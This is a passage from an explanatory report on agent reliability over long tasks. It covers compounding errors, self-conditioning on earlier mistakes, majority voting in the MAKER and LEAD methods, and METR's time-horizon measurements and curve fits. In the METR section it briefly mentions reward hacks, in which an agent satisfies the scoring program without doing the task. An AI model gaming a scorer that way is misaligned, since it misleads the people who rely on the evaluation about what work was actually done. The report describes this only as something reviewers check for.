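- They told the models to recheck the total at every turn. Gemma3 improved at first but ran out of room for text sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made new mistakes while rechecking.
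- They took a majority vote among several answers at each turn, which brought only a marginal gain.
- They showed the model only the most recent turns. This helped considerably, but it suits a running sum, where the new total depends only on the last total and the next word. A refund agent that lost the start of a conversation might forget the order number.

Thinking does not protect a model in every setting. Nam and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro use up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) for reasoning, but planted wrong answers still lowered its accuracy on geometry problems.

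Long reasoning also consists of steps that can go wrong. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, examined puzzles in which a model has to rearrange a set of items through an exact series of moves. Without tools, models fell to 50% accuracy when the puzzles required between 19 and 31 moves. The researchers propose that the error rate rises steadily during the reasoning, from a starting rate e by an amount c at each step. The probability that m steps are all correct is then at most

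exp(−me − cm(m + 1)/2).

For GPT-4o, c is estimated at about 0.001. With a starting error rate of 1%, this shortens the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 28. The exact curve is uncertain because the model was fitted to overall accuracy on puzzles of different lengths, without directly measuring the error rate at each step. The practical remedy is more certain. On these puzzles, models that could hand the calculation to a program scored 76% to 94%, compared with 17% to 42% for written reasoning alone.

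### Step counts from 2025 and later tests

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps a model could do in a single reply. They gave it a list of words all at once, asked for the sum, and searched for the longest list on which it was right at least 80% of the time. The error rates below follow from the horizon formula with s = 80%, assuming constant accuracy.

| Model | Steps in one reply | Implied error rate per step |
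|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

All four models reasoned before they answered. Without reasoning, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not complete more than six steps, while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 completed over 100.

These scores show what models could do in 2025, based on 20 to 50 runs per model. They are weak evidence of how a model would perform over a conversation of 2,000 turns, because the model receives the whole list at once. A model could also, in principle, learn to add many numbers in parallel. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a chain of matrix multiplications, which is harder to do in parallel, and again found that reasoning greatly increased the number of steps models could complete.

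Later experiments use other tasks, so their scores can't be added to the table. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Schweim and Ahmad, 2026) reports that GPT-5 completed the deepest chains of tasks and recovered from errors most often. But some smaller models that completed only moderately long chains also recovered well, so a deployer can't infer one ability from the other.

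Pai and Xian (2026) tested something closer to an agent's work in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*. They had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a text, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier results. The tools did the arithmetic perfectly, but the model had to call them in order and pass four large numbers along correctly. At 99% accuracy per call, the p^n formula predicts a success rate of 14%. On one provider's servers, the model produced the right fingerprint in 21 of the 34 runs that reached an answer, or 62%. Another 71 runs gave no answer, and if they all count as failures, the rate falls to 20%. Some of the 71 were development runs that the researchers had aborted, so the true rate is probably between 20% and 62%.

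Success depended on keeping the model's earlier reasoning in its context. Without it, runs usually collapsed within the first 12 to 24 calls. This seems to conflict with the running-sum experiment, where the thinking models did well even though the software deleted their earlier reasoning. The tasks and models differ, so a deployer has to find out whether keeping or deleting earlier reasoning works better for its own agent.

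Current models still do worse on longer chains. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests how well models write code for simulated 3D worlds. In one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra in one scaffold and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code scored about a fifth as high on 13-step chains as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra declined much less in another scaffold, Codex CLI. Ordinary compounding may account for much of these declines, since the benchmark does not separate it from a rise in the error rate.

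### Testing an agent late in a run

A subtask test normally begins with a clean history, while the same subtask in a real run may come after 80 turns of messages, tool results and mistakes. The test can therefore overstate the agent's accuracy at that point. A deployer can check by running the subtask at the start, after a long correct history, and after an equally long history that contains errors. If accuracy drops only in the last case, removing or correcting the errors is a better first step than shortening the conversation.

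Such tests should also include irrelevant text. In Serval's ledger, Qwen3-8B made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps when it saw only the records. When a block of irrelevant text preceded each record, the model made numbering errors in all 20 runs, but its accuracy at adding the numbers in each record hardly changed, a difference that a single overall score could have hidden.

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to tell whether an agent does worse in a long run than compounding alone would predict. The tester measures each stage from a correct starting point, multiplies the success rates, and compares the product with the success rate of complete runs:

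residual = ln(expected success / observed success).

If an agent completes each of four repairs 80% of the time, the expected success rate for all four is 0.8^4, or 41%. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual is 1.4, and something beyond compounding is probably wrong. A residual near zero means that compounding alone can account for the failures. A negative residual means that the agent did better than the product predicted, as the models did in the APIFlow-Bench chains described earlier. The residual does not identify the cause, so the tester has to look for it by changing one thing at a time, as Sinha and colleagues did with the planted errors.

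Coding agents do much better when each step starts from correct code. *ChainSWE* (2026) tests agents on series of bugs in the same project. Peng and colleagues report that average accuracy per bug was 58.9% when the testers installed the correct fixes for all earlier bugs before the agent began the next one. Accuracy fell to 36.5% when the agent had to build on its own earlier changes, though it started each bug with a fresh conversation. The paper cites a similar gap from *SWE-Milestone* (2026), where agents scored around 80% or higher on separate stages of a software project, but none scored above about 38% when it had to carry its own code from stage to stage.

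If each ChainSWE conversation starts afresh, self-conditioning on the conversation can't explain the gap, because the earlier mistakes are only in the code. In the running-sum experiment, by contrast, nothing exists outside the conversation. No tool returns an error message, no database keeps a wrong entry, and the model can discover its mistake only by redoing the sum. A real agent may do better because it gets feedback and can repair errors, or worse because its mistakes change the system it works on. Sinha and colleagues accept that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, though it may not even be necessary for an agent that can use a calculator.

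Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic settings by reading annotated records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which poses questions for a general assistant, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. They included cases in which an agent kept repeating a failed action or misjudged its progress because of its own earlier output. These judgements were subjective, and an agent can repeat a failed action for other reasons, such as failing to find an alternative.

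Replacing wrong replies with correct ones improves later accuracy in the running sum, but a similar edit can lower it when the error also exists outside the conversation. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this on agents that fill in a plan, for example by choosing meals for a week. They stopped 319 runs after the agent had saved a wrong choice, then let GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue. With the history untouched, the models got 50% of the next few entries right. When the researchers changed the history to show the correct choice but left the wrong one in the plan, the figure dropped to 44%. A note that pointed out the error and gave the correct choice raised it to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. A deployer who edits a mistake out of an agent's history also has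 to correct it in the underlying system, or tell the agent that it is still there.

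## A million steps without an error: splitting a task and voting on each step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system designed to keep a model's earlier mistakes out of its input so that they cannot mislead it. MAKER split a puzzle into 1,048,575 moves, started a fresh model call for each move, and repeated each call until one answer won a vote. It completed the puzzle without a mistake.

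The puzzle was the Towers of Hanoi. Twenty disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to move them all to the third peg. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 (1,048,575) moves. According to Meyerson and colleagues, leading models working alone can usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but their success rate drops sharply to zero with more.

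### One move per call

Each call receives the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move with another disk. The model replies with its move and the resulting position, and the scaffold passes both to the next call.

The scaffold repeats the question until one answer has k more votes than any other. Two votes count as the same answer only if both the move and the new position match exactly. The scaffold discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, including any reply whose position does not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. The researchers call this *red-flagging*.

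Before the full run, they estimated each model's error rate on a sample of moves and projected the cost of a 95% chance of success. These are some of the estimates in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, at 2025 prices:

| Model | Error rate per move | Lead required (k) | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
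| GPT-4.1 nano | 36% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 12 | $71,200 |

The researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini over the cheaper gpt-oss-20B because a run needs millions of calls and OpenAI's servers were more reliable. Error rates stayed about the same with more disks, but in the running-sum experiment accuracy fell as the conversation grew.

One success in one trial shows, at 95% confidence, only that the success rate is above 5%. The voting records are better evidence. After the first three rounds, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, which matches the theory. Accepting the first answer to receive three votes, a weaker rule, would also have solved the whole puzzle.

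### Why voting works

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, and samples are independent. With k = 3, the right answer wins if the votes are right, wrong, right, right, right, which has probability p^4 × (1 − p). Reversing every vote makes the wrong answer win, with probability (1 − p)^4 × p. The second probability is ((1 − p)/p)^3 times the first.

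Every winning sequence has a reversed partner like this, and the winner always has exactly k more votes than the loser. The ratio is therefore the same for every pair:

chance of a wrong winner / chance of a right winner = ((1 − p)/p)^k.

When errors are rare, the chance of a wrong winner is itself about ((1 − p)/p)^k. Over a task of s steps,

success = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

If k = 1, the first answer wins and the formula reduces to the p^n model. For the 20-disk puzzle and a model that is right 99% of the time, it gives:

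| Lead required (k) | Wrong winner on one move | Success on the whole puzzle | Average calls per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically never | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically never | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

Raising k by one makes a wrong winner 99 times rarer and adds about one vote per move, so the required lead k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. With k = 5, the same model would have a 99% chance of completing 100 million steps. A less accurate model needs many more votes. At GPT-4.1 nano's error rate of 36%, reaching a lead of 29 takes about 100 votes per move.

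The steps also have to be small, because two long answers match only if every part matches. A model with 99% accuracy per move gets 1,000 moves in a row right about once in 23,000 attempts. Under the paper's cost formula, giving each call 100 moves roughly doubles the expected cost of a 95% chance of success, and giving it 1,000 multiplies the cost by more than 10,000.

### When samples share a mistake

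If the same wrong answer is more likely than the right one, voting makes the error more likely. When a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, the right answer wins the vote only 23% of the time at k = 3 and 16% at k = 4. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time on every move except one, where it makes the same mistake 60% of the time. Its average accuracy is still 99%, but that one move cuts its chance of completing the puzzle at k = 4 from 99% to 16%.

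A sample of moves can easily miss such a case. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times. At 95% confidence, the full puzzle could still contain about 300 moves that the model always gets wrong.

Some errors were shared between votes. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the whole puzzle. The researchers counted many more when they accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Red-flagging removed some of the shared errors.

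The most difficult move took 18 votes. In the wrong replies that the paper reproduces, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. The model wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so these replies counted as different answers, which made it easier for the right answer to win.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, argue that the Towers of Hanoi suits voting unusually well. With up to 12 disks, they found no move on which o4-mini's error rate exceeded 8%. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also attributes failures on a version of the puzzle to an accumulation of small random errors. Pushkin and Abbé therefore tried voting on Checkers Jumping, in which n red and n blue pieces swap sides on a single row of cells. They gave the model the strategy, made a separate call for each move and required a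 lead of three votes. GPT-5.2 had these success rates:

| Pieces of each colour | Moves | One call per move | With voting | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the 288-move puzzle almost every time but never solved the 255-move one, so length alone can't explain the failures. It got most moves right nearly every time, but on a few moves of the 255-move puzzle it was wrong more than half the time.

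Pushkin and Abbé's own method, LEAD, restores some of the context that MAKER removes. LEAD accepts a move if several samples agree on it. If they disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and LEAD settles the disputed move by a vote among those predictions. GPT-5.2 could often get a difficult move right when it started from an earlier position. On the 255-move puzzle, LEAD used five to six times as many tokens as simple voting. It can also accept a wrong move if the samples agree on it, and for the 323-move puzzle the researchers had to increase the number of initial samples from 17 to 70.

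The comparison left out red-flagging, and Pushkin and Abbé say it is unclear how well red-flagging could catch errors that a model makes consistently. It might have helped a good deal on the hardest moves they examined, where o4-mini tended to drop a piece from a long row of one colour and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. A program that counts the pieces would reject both boards, just as MAKER rejects a position with a missing disk. Where ordinary software can check an answer, a deployer should use that check before relying on votes.

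Meyerson and colleagues had already warned that a single abnormally difficult step can make a long task fail. They suggest rewording the question between votes, in case the exact wording triggers the mistake. Another option is to use different models, which struggled with largely different moves in Checkers Jumping. But different models can also make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

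Agreement among samples from one model also does not show that the answer is right. On difficult science questions, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that small models often did worse with a vote among 64 samples than with a single answer, and that agreement in a few samples did not show which questions voting would help with. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers more likely to match. Switching to a reasoning model may therefore reduce errors but make voting less effective at correcting those that remain.

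### Which tasks can be split this way

The researchers knew how to divide the puzzle before they began, and a list of disks contained all the information each call needed. Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, describes MAKER in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) as executing a known plan and says planning is the next step. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini divide multiplication problems into smaller ones and vote on the divisions as well as the answers. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit problem in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

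A short program could solve either kind of problem without a language model. Meyerson and colleagues accept this for the Towers of Hanoi but say they wanted to test reliability over many steps. They answer the objection that real tasks often tolerate a few errors by saying that some safety-critical systems do not, and that a strict test exposes errors researchers might otherwise overlook.

The refund agent meets some of the conditions. Its developers know most of the subtasks in advance, and the scaffold can pass an order number or an amount exactly. But the decision about the returns policy may depend on something the customer mentioned ten messages earlier. If the scaffold leaves that detail out, every sample lacks it, and voting can't make up for it because voting only corrects random errors. In the earlier example, the lookup returned an older order for the same lamp, so the vote on the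 policy would have been to refuse the refund however many samples were taken.

Free text is also harder to vote on, because two good replies to a customer rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to judge whether answers are equivalent, though it can make mistakes too. For a payment, the scaffold has to collect votes on the proposed amount and recipient before it sends money, or the customer might receive three refunds.

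When a task does split cleanly, the agent is both more reliable and easier to test. In a system like MAKER, every real call starts with a clean history, as a subtask test does, so the test closely resembles the work. The tester should run each case several times and look for cases where the agent usually gives the same wrong answer, because voting can't fix these and an average score can hide them. For example, if the shop runs each of its 200 old complaints ten times, a complaint that the agent gets wrong eight times needs attention even if the overall score is 98%.

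Dividing a task among several agents can also make performance worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same tools and computing budget. A team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides into fairly separate parts. On a planning task in which each step constrained the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The moves in the Towers of Hanoi also depend on each other, but MAKER passes the complete position from one step to the next. The agents in Kim and colleagues' teams had to compress what they knew into messages, which could leave out information that another agent needed.

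### A form instead of a free-running agent

Voting makes each step more reliable. Giving the model fewer steps also reduces compounding. Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, tested this on static analysis, which means examining a program's code without running it. A tool called Joern turns the code into a searchable graph, but users have to write queries in a specialised language. Narasimhan had language models translate questions written in ordinary English, such as how a user's input reaches a database call in the function "processOrder".

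In the structured design, the model fills in a form with the type of query, the function where the data enters, the call the data should reach, and what the answer should include. Ordinary software then writes the query and sends it to Joern. The model never deals with the query language and usually makes a single tool call.

The free-running agent has five tools, including ones for finding functions, finding calls and tracing data. It takes up to ten steps, using the result of each to decide what to do next, and then writes its answer. In a third design, the model writes the Joern query directly.

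Narasimhan wrote 20 questions about two Java projects and ran each question three times with each design. With Qwen 2.5 72B, the structured design answered 58.3% correctly, direct queries 43.3% and the agent 25.0%. The agent used about eight times as many tokens as the structured design on average, and it never solved a question that the structured design failed all three times. The order was the same for two smaller models, though they often failed to fill in the form correctly. Narasimhan excluded the agent's results for Llama 3.3 70B because 36 of its 60 runs had technical failures.

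The agent sometimes misread a large set of results, kept exploring without reaching an answer, or found the right result and then reported it wrongly. Narasimhan points out that at 90% accuracy per step, a run of average length would succeed about 59% of the time, but acknowledges that the experiment did not isolate compounding as the cause. Compounding alone would bring success down to 25% over the average of 4.8 steps only if accuracy were about 75% per step. Other causes clearly contributed. Eight of the 60 runs reached the ten-step limit without an answer, and the grader penalised differences in format between the agent's written answers and Joern's output. A more lenient comparison raised the agent's score to 35%.

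The test also favoured the structured design, because Narasimhan wrote both the questions and the software that turned forms into queries, and made sure the software covered every question. The models were older open ones with at most 72 billion parameters, so a current agent might do much better. The result is still a good reason to try a form before building an agent, at least when users ask predictable kinds of question. If a question doesn't fit the form, someone has to extend the form and its software, whereas an agent can try to answer with the tools it has.

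## Success rate and task length: METR's software tasks

METR measures a task's length by how long a person would need to complete it, because someone who gives an agent a programming job can often estimate that but rarely knows how many steps the agent will take. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the length of task that METR expects it to complete half the time. People who deploy agents usually need a much higher success rate, and researchers disagree about how to use the 50% horizon to estimate the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time.

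### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tasks that come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program scores each result as a pass or a fail. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long, because 2 is the square root of 1 × 4.

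*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically collects about four human attempts per task. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, so it used an expert's figure for those.

METR next connects the model to a scaffold, adjusts the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers check the runs for *reward hacks*, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

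Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's results. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, success is 1/2. If h is ten hours and b is 1, the agent completes 80% of tasks that take a person two and a half hours and 20% of tasks that take 40 hours. Statisticians call this curve *log-logistic*.

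A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person ten hours. It does not mean that an agent can work alone for ten hours, a misreading that METR (2026) tried to correct in January. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an employee who already knows the code may need much less time. Repetition doesn't make a task longer. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. By the same reasoning, a shop's thousand daily refunds are a thousand short tasks.

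### From one hour to a working week

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 with 170 tasks. Ord (2025) reports in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The 50% horizon of leading models had been doubling about every seven months.

Models soon outgrew the tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of those 31. By March, it estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and was nearly too easy for the leading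 models. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published its current results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the technology news site The Information for the main figures: models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

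The models did worse on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

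The gap probably exists partly because developers train models by rewarding results that software can check, and software can check code and mathematics more easily than a choice of research direction. OpenAI has reported a similar gap between METR's older tasks and the work its own employees delegate. A horizon of a working week is therefore evidence about well-specified software tasks, and a deployer can't assume that the agent can do a week of an employee's ordinary work.

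### The half-life hypothesis

In May 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for the fall in success. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time, however far it has got. This chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far, is the *hazard rate*. If the hazard rate is constant, success falls by half with every additional h of task length:

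success = 2^(−t / h).

The 50% horizon would then be a *half-life*, like that of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, because it would have to get through both days.

This is the earlier p^n model with minutes of human work in place of steps. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all necessary, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes. His model predicts that the 80% horizon is 32% as long as the 50% horizon. The measured figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

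The constant-hazard model fitted people less well. They completed about half of the 90-minute tasks. Under the model, they would have completed about 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed over 20%. Ord thought people might be better at repairing their mistakes. He also pointed out that the results combined people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton tested the hypothesis by fitting a *Weibull* curve, which engineers and doctors use when the risk of failure changes over time:

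S(t) = exp(−(t / scale)^k).

S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, and the scale sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and Ord's model applies. If k is above 1, the hazard rises with time, as it does in a machine that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls with time. With a k of 0.6, the hazard rate ten hours into a task is about 40% of what it was after one hour.

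Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. In February, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate. He noted that the models' k values clustered around 0.6 and had barely changed as models improved, while k for people was about 0.37.

The table compares three curves that all have a 50% horizon of ten hours.

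| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A lower k makes success more likely on very long tasks and less likely on short ones. Someone who assumed a constant hazard would therefore underestimate the agent's chance of success on a 40-hour project and overestimate it on a six-minute task.

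### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

Most deployers care about the short end of the curve, where an agent might be reliable enough to work unsupervised. Under a Weibull curve, the length of task that an agent completes with probability p is

horizon at p = h × (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/k).

If the 50% horizon is ten hours, or 600 minutes, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of 600 × (ln 0.99 / ln 0.5) = 600 × 0.0145, or about 9 minutes. With k = 0.6, the factor of 0.0145 becomes 0.0145^(1/0.6), or 0.00086, and the 99% horizon is about half a minute.

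Ord reports that the 99% horizon from METR's log-logistic curve is 20 times as long as the one from the Weibull curve. In this example, it would be about ten minutes. The log-logistic curve fitted the data slightly better, but Ord still slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance. He concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

The ratio of 20 does not hold for every model. METR's March log-logistic fit for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Extending that fit to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, while METR's Weibull fit gives about 8 seconds. These estimates are closer because the two fits nearly agree at both 50% and 80% for this model. Both estimates depend on a part of the curve that the data hardly constrain.

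Such figures may mean little, as applying the formula to people shows. With k = 0.37, a person with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have a 99% horizon of 0.4 seconds, yet skilled programmers can be trusted with a one-second task. The curve describes the results for tasks of moderate length but gives absurd figures when extrapolated this far.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. To measure one, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Showing a failure rate below 1% at a single task length takes 299 trials without a failure, by the calculation given earlier for subtask tests. METR's 2026 suite had 228 tasks to cover every length from a second to more than 20 hours, and repeating them adds runs without testing the agent in new situations.

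The same lack of data affects the 80% horizon. In its March note, METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline score, fell from 12 hours to 9, even though none of its results had got worse. The formula has only two adjustable numbers, h and b, so a few failures on easy tasks make the whole curve slope more gently, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks. METR (2026) therefore warns that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent measurement.

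METR also compared about a dozen ways of fitting the data. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR then tested how well each method predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The Weibull and the log-logistic did about equally well, and a log-logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best.

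The choice of curve also affects how long a deployer might have to wait for reliable agents. Suppose the 50% horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months and the curve keeps its shape. With a constant hazard, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon did. With k = 0.6, the lag would be about three years. The doubling trend is also open to dispute. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four models of progress fitted METR's data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

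### Why a falling curve need not mean a falling hazard

METR's data do not establish that an agent's risk of failure falls as it gets further into a task, although a k below 1 suggests this. In a medical trial, researchers record when each patient dies, so they can see whether the risk falls over time. METR compares tasks of different lengths and records only whether each run passed or failed, so its results don't show whether an agent that failed a ten-hour task went wrong early or late.

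A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks are easy for the agent, with a half-life of 20 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of two hours. The hazard is constant in both groups.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 93% | 50% | 72% |
| 4 hours | 87% | 25% | 56% |
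| 8 hours | 76% | 6% | 41% |
| 10 hours | 71% | 3% | 37% |
| 20 hours | 50% | 0.1% | 25% |

Across all tasks, the success rate falls by 28%, from 100% to 72%, as task length increases from zero to two hours. It falls by only 10%, from 41% to 37%, between eight hours and ten. The hazard appears to fall by almost two-thirds because the mix of tasks the agent succeeds on changes with length, not because the agent becomes less likely to fail as a run goes on. It fails nearly all the long hard tasks, so most of its successes on eight-hour tasks are on easy ones, where the hazard was low from the start.

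A Weibull curve drawn through the overall success rates at 2 and 20 hours has a k of 0.62, close to the value for real agents. However, the curve badly underestimates success on short tasks. It predicts a 99% horizon of about 25 seconds, but the true figure for this mixture is about three minutes.

Ord had warned of this effect in a footnote in May 2025, and there is good evidence that METR's tasks are mixed in this way. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. If the agent had an even chance on every task, six runs of a task would all have the same result only 3% of the time.

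Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If METR's curve gave the right chance of success for every task and the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs on a task should have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. Tasks of the same length evidently differ greatly in difficulty for a given agent.

This does not prove that the hazard is constant within each task. It might fall as an agent learns the code, or rise as mistakes accumulate, as the self-conditioning in the running-sum experiment suggests. The human value of 0.37 has the same weakness because both the tasks and the people varied, so it is weak evidence that people correct mistakes better than agents do.

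If the hazard really fell during a run, it would make sense for a deployer to supervise the agent closely at the start and less later on. If the curve comes from a mixture of tasks, relaxing supervision during a long run would be a mistake, and it would help more to identify the tasks that are hard for the agent and give those to people. The deployer could find them by running a sample of its own tasks several times each and seeing which ones the agent consistently fails.

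### Human time as a measure of difficulty

All these curves assume that the time a task takes humans is a reasonable guide to how hard it is for an agent. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks by estimating each task's difficulty for AI and comparing it with the human time. They made the estimates with *item response theory*, a set of methods that exam designers use to estimate how hard each question is and how able each candidate is from who answered what correctly.

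Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty hardly changed among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

The flat stretch is another reason to doubt that the curves describe the course of a single run. If they were survival curves, it would mean that agents hardly ever fail between the second minute and the thirtieth, then start failing again. More plausibly, the half-hour tasks in this suite happen to be little harder for an AI than the two-minute ones.

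By all 12 of their measures, Nguyen and Fithian's curves, which allow for the flat stretch, predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a log-logistic baseline. Most of the improvement came from older models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the different curves nearly coincided, so the study gives little reason to revise their 50% horizons. It does not challenge the exponential trend either. But the researchers warn that there could be other flat or steep stretches at longer task lengths, which matters now that METR has added tasks that take people much longer.

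Outside software, the time a task takes a human may predict very little about whether an AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work by METR that found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A deployer who wants an agent to process invoices should first check that longer invoices are harder for it.

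### Errors in the human times

The human times are uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the contributor distrusts the figures for their own task, because METR's data list 18 hours for the easy version and 10 for the hard version.

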